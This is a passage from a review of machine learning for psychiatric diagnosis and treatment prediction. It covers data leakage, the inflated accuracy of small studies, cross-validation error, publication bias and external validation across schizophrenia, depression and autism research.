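The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without. These analyses also differed in their data and models, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. But in six papers that tried both ways of splitting the same recordings, average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when each person's recordings were all in either the training set or the test set.

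*Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and reported that researchers frequently selected features on the full data set, but gave no count. In epilepsy research, *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* found leakage in all 15 studies that selected features.

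Results affected by leakage can influence other research for years. A prominent 2017 article reported that a model could identify young people with suicidal thoughts. According to Rosenblatt and colleagues, later researchers found that the model had no predictive power once they removed the leakage from its feature selection. The journal retracted the article, but by then other publications had cited it about 250 times.

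Readers of many papers cannot tell whether leakage occurred. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* cites a review of 153 applications of machine learning in mental health, of which 37% gave no details of data preparation. Stating that a study used ten-fold cross-validation does not show whether the researchers selected the features before or after splitting the subjects. Published code would usually show the order, but the data and the finished model were not publicly available for 82% of the 153 applications.

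## Why accuracy measured on few subjects is unreliable

Published psychiatric studies with more subjects tend to report lower accuracy, even though a model that learns from more people should predict at least as well. In the 55 autism studies that Vabalas and colleagues surveyed, the median sample was 80 people, and reported accuracy correlated at −0.70 with the logarithm of the sample size. Sample size therefore accounted for 49% of the variation in accuracy, even though the studies used many different classifiers and kinds of data. The correlation was −0.64 among the 41 brain imaging studies and −0.90 among nine studies that used other data, such as eye tracking or gene expression.

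Schizophrenia research has the same pattern. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, plotted accuracy against sample size for studies that used structural brain scans. Small studies reached 90% or more. Above 50 people per group, the best accuracy fell steadily, and above 150 per group, it was below 70%. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected 642 brain imaging studies, many of them psychiatric, with a median sample of 89. Accuracy usually fell as samples grew. Depression was an exception, but the collection included no large depression studies.

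Small samples are still common. Most of the 25 ADHD studies that Walle and Bargshady reviewed had fewer than 100 participants. About 37% of the 153 mental health applications described in *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* used models trained on 150 people or fewer.

Leakage explains part of the pattern, since it inflates accuracy most in small studies. But small studies can report accuracies that are far too high even without leakage.

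### The error of a measured accuracy

Suppose that a finished classifier is right for a share a of all the people it might be used on. Give each test subject a score of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. These scores average a and have a variance of a(1 − a). The measured accuracy is the mean of n such scores, so if the test subjects are independent of one another, its standard error is

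√(a(1 − a) / n)

Here n is the number of people in the test set only. If a study recruits 100 people and sets aside 20 for testing, its measured accuracy has the error of a sample of 20. The table gives the error for a classifier whose true accuracy is 61%.

| Test subjects | Standard error | Range of 95% of measured accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 40% to 82% |
| 100 | 5 points | 51% to 71% |
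| 300 | 3 points | 55% to 67% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 58% to 64% |

Halving the sampling error in measured accuracy takes four times as many test subjects. If a classifier's true accuracy is 61%, the test set needs about 366 people for 95% of measured accuracies to fall within 5 percentage points of it (1.96² × 0.61 × 0.39 / 0.05²).

Balanced accuracy has a larger standard error than plain accuracy if one group is small, because half of it depends on that group alone. In the average imaging study of psychosis risk, 25 of 97 people convert to psychosis. If the true accuracy were 61% in both groups, the standard error would be 5.7 percentage points for balanced accuracy and 5.0 for plain accuracy.

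The formula also assumes that every diagnosis is correct. Schnack and Kahn cite field trials in which clinicians' agreement on schizophrenia and bipolar disorder had a kappa of 0.46 to 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If the test labels have a kappa of κ, a classifier with a true accuracy of a will score about

κa + (1 − κ)/2

With κ = 0.5, even a perfect classifier would score only 75%. Research teams that use structured interviews get more reliable diagnoses, but 95% accuracy in a small study still requires labels that are almost always right. Recruiting more people does not reduce labeling error.

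### Why cross-validation errs by more

Cross-validation tests every subject, so n is the size of the whole sample, but the formula still understates the error. It applies to one fixed model, whereas each new sample of patients would produce different models, some better than others. The predictions also depend on one another. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their subjects, so a few unusual people can skew all ten models in the same way.

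Varoquaux measured the total error by simulation. The data came from two groups that a linear support vector machine could tell apart with 75% accuracy. Varoquaux cross-validated the classifier on a small sample, compared the result with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new cases, and repeated this 1,000 times. He tested both leave-one-out cross-validation, which uses each subject in turn as the test set, and cross-validation with 50 random splits, each with 20% of the subjects in the test set. The table gives the margins that contained about 90% of the errors and the margins a researcher would have calculated from the spread of scores across the folds.

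| Subjects | Leave-one-out: actual | Leave-one-out: calculated | 50 splits: actual | 50 splits: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

For 100 subjects, the simple formula gives an error of ±7 percentage points in accuracy. Varoquaux recommends assuming about ±10, which is roughly the error an earlier study found in real brain scans. Most of this error comes from which subjects happen to be in the sample. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule, which needs no training, the errors were about the same.

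With 50 splits, the calculated margins are only about a quarter of the actual ones, because the calculation treats 50 overlapping tests as independent. A common correction, which Datta and Miranda Soberanis used in their Parkinson's study, multiplies the variance of the scores by

1/J + n_test/n_train

instead of 1/J, where J is the number of scores. For 50 splits with 20% of subjects in each test set, this is 0.27 instead of 0.02. The margin becomes 3.7 times as wide, which closes most of the gap in the table.

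Repeating the splits does make the estimate itself more precise, up to a point. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of the average over K random splits as

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second approaches τ, which only more subjects can reduce. In simulations with 20% of the data in each test set, 200 splits were as good as a test set about five times larger for ridge regression and 15 times larger for a less stable method. Five times 20% is the whole sample, so for ridge the gain was roughly what one would get by testing everybody once. The gains were smaller when there were very few subjects to train on.

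A 2014 public competition illustrates these errors in psychiatric data. Entrants used scans from 86 people to build a classifier for schizophrenia, and the organisers tested each entry on two further groups, of 30 and 28 people. Varoquaux found that an entry's two scores commonly differed by up to about 15 points.

### Thousands of small studies from one large data set

In 2018, about 170 people in 49 teams competed to distinguish patients with depression from healthy people using structural brain scans. The organisers provided data on 2,240 people from two German research projects. The teams' entries were between 60% and 65% accurate on a large independent test set, although many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. Neuhaus and Popescu had pooled earlier studies and found that balanced accuracy was lower in larger samples for depression (r = −0.32), schizophrenia (−0.34) and ADHD (−0.43).

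In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) used the competition data to find out what small studies would have reported. They kept 934 patients and 934 healthy controls, with 58,255 voxels per person, and used a linear support vector machine with default settings. It was 61% accurate on the whole data set. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people, each half patients and half controls, and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each sample as if it were a separate study.

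With 20 people, estimates of accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%. With 100 people, they still ranged from 35% to 81%. The chance of an estimate of 70% or more fell from 13% with 20 people to 2% with 100.

In cross-validation, a small study has both a small training set and a small test set. Flint and colleagues varied the two sizes separately. To study training size, they trained models on 4 to 150 people and tested each model on 300. To study test size, they trained a single model on 1,254 people and tested it on groups of 4 to 150.

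| Experiment | 20 people: range (standard deviation) | 100 people: range (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Small training and test sets | 10% to 95% (15) | 35% to 81% (6) |
| Small training set only | 32% to 69% (7.1) | 51% to 70% (3.0) |
| Small test set only | 35% to 95% (10) | 51% to 79% (4) |

No model trained on 20 people scored above 69% when the test set was 300. Very high scores appeared only with small test sets. Training on few people produced some very poor models, but accuracy stopped improving beyond about 30 training subjects. Flint and colleagues attribute this plateau to the simple rule that a linear classifier learns, and expect more complex models to benefit from larger training sets.

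In the experiment with small test sets, 30% of groups of 20 and 13% of groups of 100 gave an accuracy of 70% or more. The formula predicts only about 4% for groups of 100 if the true accuracy is 61%. Flint and colleagues drew all of these groups from the same pool of 300 people, so the percentages partly reflect that pool. The classifier may have done better in it than it would in general. An accuracy of about 65% in the pool would be well within the expected error for 300 people and would bring the prediction close to 13%.

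The estimate of 10% is more surprising than the estimate of 95%. A fixed classifier with a true accuracy of 61% would classify two or fewer of 20 people correctly about three times in a million. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes such low estimates more likely when the sample is balanced. Leaving out one patient leaves nine patients and ten controls for training, which makes a model with little signal more likely to predict "control", the wrong answer for the left-out patient.

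Two further checks suggest that the results do not depend on this classifier or on brain scans. Flint and colleagues repeated the analysis with 48 other pipelines, including some that used random forests, curved decision boundaries, principal component analysis or feature selection, and found the same pattern in all of them. They also tried a dummy classifier that ignored the scans and guessed according to the proportions of patients and controls. Its true accuracy was exactly 50%, but its measured accuracy also varied widely in small samples.

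### How symmetric error becomes inflation

Small studies look better on average only when their results are selected. Chance alone is about as likely to lower a measured accuracy as to raise it, but researchers choose which of their analyses to report, and then they and the journals choose which studies to publish.

Varoquaux tested how choosing the best of several pipelines can inflate accuracy, using scans of one person who was looking at pictures of faces and places. The labels were swapped in every other session, which left nothing consistent to predict, so the expected accuracy was 50%. Varoquaux ran almost 50 standard pipelines, which differed in the classifier, the number of voxels selected and how much the images were smoothed. With all 12 sessions, the pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. With six sessions the best score was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher with four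 sessions could have tried a few reasonable options and found a classifier that appeared to work. Scans of one person resemble each other more than scans of different people do, so the figures would be different in a psychiatric study, but choosing the best pipeline would inflate accuracy in the same way.

Suppose ten pipelines all have a true accuracy of 61%, and their errors correlate at 0.8 because they are tested on the same people. On average, the best of the ten will score about 7.5 percentage points above its true accuracy with 20 test subjects, 3.4 points with 100 and 1.1 points with 1,000. Nested cross-validation corrects only for choices made inside it. If a researcher runs the whole procedure on ten kinds of features and reports the best result, the reported accuracy will again be inflated.

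In *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019) applied four classifiers to three kinds of features at five sites, with 956 people in all, and published all 60 results. The median balanced accuracy was about 59%. The two best results, both from deep neural networks, were just over 70%, in line with earlier studies. When the researchers applied those two models to the other four sites, accuracy was between 49% and 61%. They point out that reporting only the 70% figures would have been misleading.

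Pooling published results does not remove this bias and can add to it. *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed depression from functional scans, used the best result from each article that tested several models on the same data.

To calculate the effect of selective publication in a simple case, suppose that many teams test a classifier with a true accuracy of 61%, and that journals publish only results significantly better than 50% (p < 0.05, one-sided).

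| Test subjects | Studies published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 78% |
| 100 | 70% | 63% |
| 300 | 99% | 61% |

Every team in this example did honest work on the same problem, but the published accuracy would still fall from 78% to 61% as studies included more subjects.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to work backwards from published accuracies to the true ones. In their model, a study of n people measures an accuracy of

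A + αn^β + error

where α and β are negative, so that true accuracy rises towards a limit A as n grows. The error has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. Its average is above zero, also in proportion to 1/√n, because researchers adjust their models after seeing test results. A study is published only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is lower for larger studies. Saidi and colleagues fitted this model to the averages and spreads of published accuracies.

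For schizophrenia studies using brain scans, the estimated limit was 73% (95% confidence interval 70% to 81%), far below the 90% reported in the small studies. A later study of 1,100 people reported 80%, which is within the interval. For autism, the estimated limit was 87% (80% to 93%), but a later study of 1,026 people reached only 75%. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's model could be improved. The correction may also have been too small. The method treats a whole field as if it had a single learning curve, and its estimates can't be checked against the true accuracy because nobody knows it.

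### Whether small samples are really easier to classify

Schnack and Kahn offer a different explanation for the high accuracies of small studies. A small study can recruit similar patients from one clinic, at the same stage of illness and with comparable treatment. A large study has to relax its criteria and recruit more widely, so its patients' brain changes may vary too much for a single pattern to describe. On this view, the high accuracies can be real but apply only to patients like those in the study. If the accuracies are instead due to chance and selection, the classifier may be of little use even for those patients.

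They describe a classifier by its effect size d, the distance between the average scores of patients and controls divided by the standard deviation within each group. Its accuracy is Φ(d/2). If a sample combines two equal subgroups of patients that share a fraction f of their distinguishing features, the effect size becomes

d × √((1 + f)/2)

With d = 2, accuracy is 84% in one subgroup. In the combined sample, it falls to 81% if the subgroups share half of their features and to 76% if they share none. Adding more subgroups lowers accuracy further.

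Schnack and Kahn drew a curve from this model that follows the decline in the schizophrenia studies, but they fitted it by eye and assumed that the subgroups shared no features (f = 0). They themselves estimated the overlap between training and test samples at about 0.6 in two smaller studies and 0.95 in a larger one. If their reasoning is extended to any number of subgroups, the effect size cannot fall below d × √f. With f = 0.6 and d = 2, accuracy would never drop below 78%, so differences between patients could not explain a fall below 70%.

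Flint and colleagues' small samples are evidence that accuracy estimates can be very high even when the subjects are not unusually similar. They drew people at random, so a sample of 20 was no more uniform than chance would make it. Their dummy classifier used no information about the patients. But they did not test samples of deliberately similar patients, so similarity might also raise accuracy.

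A direct test would compare accuracy in groups of similar patients with accuracy in mixed groups, using the same methods and publishing every result. Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, with 5,365 people from 30 cohorts. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they divided patients by sex, age at first episode, number of episodes or use of antidepressants, although they had expected it to improve. This counts against homogeneity as the main explanation, though each subgroup was uniform in only one respect and still included data from many clinics and scanners.

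*AI-based dimensional neuroimaging system for characterizing heterogeneity in brain structure and function*, which describes a consortium for studying varieties of depression, argues the opposite. Recent multi-site studies that used structural scans had accuracies of 52% to 75%, and the best result came from a cohort of 230 patients, all currently depressed, and 77 controls. If the 75% is plain rather than balanced accuracy, a rule that classifies everyone as depressed would do equally well.

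Evidence from other disorders is mixed. Varoquaux cites a study by Abraham and colleagues in which pooling data from several sites improved the prediction of autism, even though pooling makes the sample more varied. Schnack and Kahn report high accuracy at every sample size for Alzheimer's disease, which doctors can define more precisely than psychiatric disorders. But *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, a later review, found that accuracy declined with sample size in studies of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, as it did in schizophrenia.

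Statistical tests for publication bias don't settle the question either. Vieira and colleagues made a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect size against its precision, for structural imaging studies of psychosis. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the overall result. The plot was lopsided towards high accuracies (p = 0.013), which the researchers took as a sign of publication bias. An earlier meta-analysis that included other kinds of scans had found no such sign. But the plot would also be lopsided if small samples were truly easier to classify.

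The explanations are compatible, and Schnack and Kahn accept that poor results from small studies may go unpublished. However, sampling error is unavoidable and large enough to produce accuracies above 90% in small studies, while there is little direct evidence that choosing similar patients raises accuracy nearly as much.

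## How models perform on new patients

External validation means testing a finished model on people from another study, site or period. Cross-validation also tests a model on people whose data were not used to build it, but they come from the same study as the training subjects. The same clinics recruited them, the same staff rated their symptoms, and they were treated under the same protocol. A model's predictions may hold only under those conditions, and cross-validation cannot reveal this because the conditions never change.

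Adding the conditions as features does not help. If every patient in a trial sees a clinician weekly, no model can learn from that trial how the number of visits affects recovery. Suppose poor sleep predicts a bad outcome in patients who have few visits but not in those who have many. A model built on the trial would give sleep no weight, so it would miss a useful predictor in a clinic with monthly visits.

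Outcome rates differ too. A model trained where 47% of patients remit will give an average forecast of about 47%. If clinicians use it where only 24% remit, its forecasts will average about twice the actual rate. The AUC would not reveal the problem, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Researchers also need to check calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and actual rates.

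Some external tests are harder than others. Testing a model on next year's patients at the same hospital changes little except the time period. Testing it at another hospital also changes the equipment, staff and local population, and testing it in another country may change the usual treatment as well.

### Five trials of antipsychotics

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models built on one schizophrenia trial work in another. It used five international trials, all funded by the drug company Janssen, in which patients received either an antipsychotic or placebo. The trials enrolled 1,962 people at 194 sites, and 1,513 of them had symptom ratings at the start and at four weeks. Outcome rates varied a lot.

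| Trial | Patients | Remission at four weeks | Average fall in symptom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 47% | 44% |
| Adults, chronic illness (1) | 430 | 30% | 27% |
| Adults, chronic illness (2) | 481 | 32% | 28% |
| Older adults | 99 | 24% | 18% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 32% | 14% |

The researchers kept every baseline measure available for more than 80% of patients. These included age and sex, psychiatric history, symptom and side-effect scales, and blood and urine tests. They added interaction terms between these measures and the treatment, for a total of 217 predictors. They fitted an elastic net and compared 400 combinations of its two penalty settings by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. They had registered the main design in 2016, before receiving the data, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

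| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training patients themselves | 72% | 66% to 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 60% | 56% to 67% | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 48% to 61% | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 50% to 58% | 2 of 5 |

Random forests showed the same pattern but overfitted the training patients even more. The pattern also held for three other definitions of a good outcome, including a 50% fall in symptoms.

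A result that is not significantly above chance can still reflect a weak signal. Only 24 of the 99 older adults remitted, so sampling error could move the measured balanced accuracy in that trial by about 11 percentage points either way. Even in the largest trial the margin of error was about 5 points, so a model with a true balanced accuracy of 54% would usually not have scored significantly above chance. The models' average balanced accuracy in another trial was 54%, although a news article, PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), reported that none got above 50%. The 54% average suggests that the models had learned something, though far too little to guide treatment.

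Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The first is that the patients differ too much. People with schizophrenia can be at very different stages of illness, and a model trained on one group may not work for another. But the models hardly transferred even between the most similar trials. The three pairs that beat chance all involved adult trials, and this pattern did not hold consistently for other definitions of outcome.

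The second explanation is that the trials did not collect the right data, or enough of it. They had no information on patients' social circumstances, which had predicted outcomes in earlier research on first-episode psychosis. Chekroud and colleagues see little evidence so far that brain scans or genetic data would improve predictions.

The third is that outcomes depend on the context of each trial, such as how it recruited patients and delivered treatment. These trials were relatively uniform, since large companies ran them using similar protocols. If differences in context prevented the models from working across these trials, they would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary clinics.

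### The case against too many predictors

Hieronymus and colleagues proposed the simpler explanation that a model with 217 predictors and 1,032 to 1,414 training patients may do badly because of the peaking phenomenon, in which accuracy falls once a model has too many weak features. They used data from 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the five that Chekroud and colleagues had used, but kept only 33 predictors, nearly all symptom ratings.

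To rule out differences between trials as a cause, they pooled all 18 trials and randomly drew training and test sets of the same sizes as in the earlier study. They then added simulated predictors unrelated to the outcome until there were as many predictors as in the earlier study.

| Model | 33 predictors | With simulated noise predictors added |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 58% | 54% (217 predictors) |
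| Random forest | 61% | 53% (137 predictors) |

These are average balanced accuracies. With the noise predictors, both models fell close to chance, and the elastic net matched the 54% from the earlier study, even though the training and test patients came from the same trials.

Hieronymus and colleagues also combined five kinds of model into an ensemble that used the 33 predictors. When trained on 384 patients, it reached a balanced accuracy of 60% on other patients from the placebo-controlled trials, and when trained on 4,384, it reached 63%. They then tested it on 1,508 patients from three trials that were not used for training or tuning. On these patients, its accuracy was 63% with 384 training patients and 68% with 4,384.

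A model usually does worse in a new study, so the rise in accuracy from 63% to 68% is surprising. The three new trials had no placebo group, and only 13% of patients lacked an outcome rating, compared with 31% in the training trials. One trial supplied 1,070 of the 1,508 patients, so the result is weak evidence of how accuracy varies from trial to trial. Some of the accuracy may also be trivial, because remission meant a rating of mild or better on eight symptoms, and patients who start close to that cut-off are more likely to reach it. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the model's success comes from this.

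A simulation study tested how easily a model can separate real predictors from noise. It compared the elastic net with ordinary logistic regression on 3,300 generated data sets of 250 to 25,000 cases. The results are percentages of the accuracy that perfect weights would give. They evidently count only the gain over chance, because guessing alone would give at least half the accuracy of perfect weights.

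| Informative predictors | Correlation of each with outcome | Noise predictors | Training cases | Elastic net | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 90 | 400 | 94% | 72% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 90 | 400 | 79% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 450 | 1,600 | 93% | 66% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 450 | 1,600 | 41% | 31% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 150 | 1,600 | 57% | 57% |

The elastic net finds strong predictors with a few hundred cases but misses most of the signal from very weak ones, even with 1,600 cases. If the 50 very weak predictors were independent and the two outcomes equally common, perfect weights would give an accuracy of about 65%. An elastic net that achieved 41% of the possible gain would be about 56% accurate, close to what real schizophrenia models achieve. Removing two thirds of the noise predictors would raise this to about 58%.

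Hieronymus and colleagues infer that psychiatric trials contain no strong linear predictors of outcome, because researchers would have found them by now. This is reasonable for measures that trials have collected for decades, such as symptoms and standard blood tests, but less convincing for those that few trials have collected. Hieronymus and colleagues recommend using prior knowledge as well as automatic selection to choose predictors, since there are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 33 predictors out of 217.

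### Whether both explanations can hold

The experiment with simulated predictors shows that too many useless predictors would be enough to produce an accuracy of 54%, but not that they did so in the earlier study. The 184 added predictors were pure noise, while some of the real measurements and interaction terms they replaced may carry signal. For the elastic net, all five accuracies that Chekroud and colleagues reported for left-out trials lie within the 95% range for random splits, with or without noise predictors, so these results fit more than one explanation. For random forests, all five fit the range with noise, and two are lower than one would expect without it.

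Useless predictors also cannot explain why accuracy fell from 60% in cross-validation to 54% in other trials, because the noise they add lowers accuracy in cross-validation as well. The models trained on four trials used data from several times as many patients as those in cross-validation, so they should have done better than 60% if noise were the only problem.

So either the trials differ in ways that matter, or the figure of 60% was too high. The figure may well have been too high, because Chekroud and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the best of 400 penalty settings, then reported that setting's performance in the same cross-validation. Nested cross-validation would have avoided this bias, which could amount to a few percentage points in trials of a few hundred people.

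A further analysis suggests that differences between the trials were modest. Hieronymus and colleagues left out each of the 18 trials in turn, trained a model on the other 17 and tested it on the one left out. For 16 of the 18 trials, accuracy was within the 95% range for random splits of the same size. About 17 would be expected if the trials did not differ. But most trials had only 100 to 500 patients, so the ranges are wide and the analysis could miss moderate differences. All the trials tested risperidone or paliperidone, two closely related drugs, so the analysis does not show that a model would transfer to patients on other drugs or in ordinary care. Hieronymus and colleagues accept that differences between trials may have contributed to the earlier result.

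Both explanations can be true, since noise makes a model worse everywhere and differences between trials can reduce its accuracy further. The evidence for noise is stronger because it comes from an experiment that changed only the number of useless predictors. But removing them raised the elastic net's accuracy by only 4 points, to 58%, so weak predictors limit accuracy under either explanation.

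The cut-off for predicting remission may also have lowered the results. Hieronymus and colleagues predicted remission only for patients whose estimated chance was above 50%, although just 35% of patients remitted. If a model's average scores for remitters and non-remitters differed by half a standard deviation, this cut-off would correctly identify 16% of remitters and 93% of non-remitters, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would give 60% from the same model. Noise makes this worse by leading to a heavier elastic net penalty, which pulls every forecast towards 35% and leaves fewer above 50%. Part of the fall from 58% to 54% may therefore reflect the cut-off rather than a worse ranking of patients.

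### Four million models of depression

Predicting a diagnosis should be easier than predicting recovery, because the illness is already present when researchers measure it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish 856 people with current or past depression from 945 healthy controls. All of them took part in a study in Münster and Marburg, Germany. The researchers used structural and functional brain scans, scans of the brain's wiring, and a polygenic score for depression.

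They trained and tested 4 million models. Average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, depending on the type of data and the method. Calling everyone healthy would have been 52.5% accurate. Even 62.0% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of many results. It is close to the 61% that Flint and colleagues found with structural scans.

Winter and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the low accuracy:

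- Combining the different types of scan did not help.
- Dividing people by age, sex, treatment or whether they were in remission did not help either, which counts against the idea that a mixed sample was hiding a clear pattern.
- Simulating perfectly reliable measurements did not significantly improve the results.
- Models trained within each city did no better, so differences between the two sites were not the main problem.

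The results for structural scans were similar in a separate cohort of 362 patients and 836 controls. This replication was only partial because it did not cover the other types of data. The models' errors suggested that symptom severity might help identify subgroups.

In the antipsychotic trials, accuracy fell when researchers moved from one study to another. In the study by Winter and colleagues, it was low from the start, even with a large sample from two sites. Depression could still leave a trace in the brain, since average differences between groups can be real but too small to classify individuals. Other measures might also work better than the ones they used.

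### A blind competition in autism

Autism has produced better results. Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022) organised a competition, described in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, in which entrants built models on public brain scans. The organisers then tested the models on scans the entrants never saw. The public set had 549 people with autism and 601 controls, and the hidden set had 398 people with autism and 569 controls. About 190 people in the hidden set came from a Paris hospital that had supplied no scans to the public set. The competition drew 589 entries from 61 teams.

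A combination of the ten best models had an AUC of 0.80 on the hidden set. The ten models did slightly better on people from the Paris hospital (a median AUC of 0.81) than on the rest of the hidden set (0.77). After the competition, the organisers tested the combined model on 628 people from a European research project, and its AUC fell to 0.72.

Traut and colleagues suspect that the fall came from differences in IQ, which was lower on average in the European sample. Sex may also have contributed. In the hidden set, 32% of controls and 12% of people with autism were female, so a rule that guessed "autism" for every male would have had an AUC of 0.60. In the European sample the figures were 35% and 27%, and the same rule would have had an AUC of 0.54. Removing sex from the features would not necessarily remove its influence, because functional connectivity partly predicts sex.

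Many entrants overfitted the public data although they knew that only the hidden set would count. They kept adjusting their models to raise their cross-validation scores on the public set. These scores rose during the competition without a comparable rise on the hidden set. Entries with a public AUC above 0.8 did no better on the hidden set than those with one between 0.6 and 0.8. Deep-learning models overfitted particularly badly, while simpler models such as logistic regression and linear support vector machines generalized well.

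More features helped in this competition. The organisers gave entrants a simple example model that used an atlas of 39 regions, which gives 741 connections. Switching to an atlas of 249 regions, with 30,876 connections, raised the AUC on functional scans from 0.66 to 0.78. Adding structural measures raised it to 0.790, close to the 0.799 of the competition's best entry. The two atlases differ in more than size, so the number of features may not be the only cause. But the result shows that cutting features does not always improve predictions. The added connections contained real signal and overlapped heavily, unlike the simulated noise in the schizophrenia experiment.

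An AUC of 0.80 is well short of what a diagnostic test needs. At one cut-off, the combined model detected 88% of people with autism but also flagged half of the controls. In a population where 1.2% of people have autism, only about 2% of those flagged would have it. A stricter cut-off detected 25% of people with autism and flagged 3% of controls. With that cut-off, about 9% of those flagged in the same population would have autism, compared with 89% in a clinic where half of the patients have it.

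The corrected analysis by Ubaida and colleagues gives a lower estimate of performance at sites that supplied no training data. A support vector machine using 6,670 values from the connectivity table had an AUC of 0.68. A graph neural network, a more complex model that treats the brain as a network of regions, had an AUC of 0.65 and was worse than chance at two of the 17 sites. In a separate experiment, a graph neural network trained on half of the participants classified them 30.5 percentage points more accurately than the other half. Its outputs were a more reliable guide to who had been in the training set (AUC 0.71) than to who had autism (AUC 0.61).

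### Recent external validations

External validation is still uncommon in research on choosing antidepressants. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies that made predictions for two or more drug treatments. Only seven tested their models externally, and these generally reported more modest results. The most impressive figures came mainly from small studies with many brain measures and no external test. One study of 49 people reported 90% accuracy after adding features from functional brain scans. Another, which used brain measures from 224 people in the EMBARC trial, reported accuracies of 87% to 95%.

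Zhukovsky and colleagues (2025) conducted one of the more encouraging externally validated studies. They used an elastic net with brain and clinical measures from 363 people in two trials, EMBARC and a Canadian one. The AUC for predicting response was 0.70 for sertraline and 0.66 for escitalopram, with balanced accuracies of 71% and 64%. These results are better than those from the antipsychotic trials, and they come from trials of two different drugs. However, two trials are too few to show how much the accuracy would vary elsewhere.

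Much larger studies that used only clinical data have had similar or slightly lower AUCs. He and colleagues report that Hughes and colleagues (2020) used records of 51,048 people at one site and 26,176 at another to predict whether patients would stay on an antidepressant, and found AUCs of 0.63 to 0.66. Benrimoh and colleagues (2025) pooled trials with 9,042 patients and ten drug treatments, and their deep-learning model had an AUC of 0.65 on patients held out from the same pool. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61% at the best cut-off.

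The review *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* describes a 2025 study by Poirot and colleagues that combined several cohorts to predict response to antidepressants from clinical data and the shape of the cortex on brain scans. In the sample as a whole, the model did no better than chance.

In psychosis, some models have predicted patients' later functioning fairly well in new samples. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* covers four studies with external validation, and accuracy fell in all of them. It dropped by only 2.3% in a study by de Nijs and colleagues, which predicted functioning three and six years later, but in one by Walter and colleagues, balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%. Predictions of whether patients would return to work or education generalized better than predictions of their quality of life, perhaps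 because employment is easier to measure consistently.

The table compares the main results. Accuracy differs between rows mostly because the tasks and data differ, so the table does not show which method is best.

| Study | Prediction | People used for training | Features | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chekroud and colleagues | Remission in schizophrenia | 1,032 to 1,414 | 217 | Each of 5 trials in turn | Balanced accuracy 54% |
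| Hieronymus and colleagues | Remission in schizophrenia | 4,384 | 33 | 1,508 people in 3 other trials | Balanced accuracy 68% |
| Traut and colleagues | Autism diagnosis | 1,150 | Up to tens of thousands | 628 people in another project | AUC 0.72 |
| Ubaida and colleagues | Autism diagnosis | About 820 | 6,670 | Each of 17 sites in turn | AUC 0.68 |
| Zhukovsky and colleagues, in the review by He and colleagues | Response to antidepressants | 363 in all | Brain and clinical measures | Across 2 trials | AUC 0.66 and 0.70 |

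Even a model that passes an external test may not help clinicians choose a treatment. Many features predict who will recover on any drug, but a clinician needs to know which drug would work best for a particular patient. He and colleagues found that most studies did not separate these two kinds of prediction and that hardly any reported calibration. They also found that only the model by Benrimoh and colleagues was designed to rank treatments for each patient. In a simulation, choosing drugs with that model raised the remission rate from 44% to 54%. This estimate relies on the model's own forecasts of how patients would have done on drugs they never took. To confirm it, researchers would have to randomise patients to treatment chosen with or without the model.

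## How many subjects are needed

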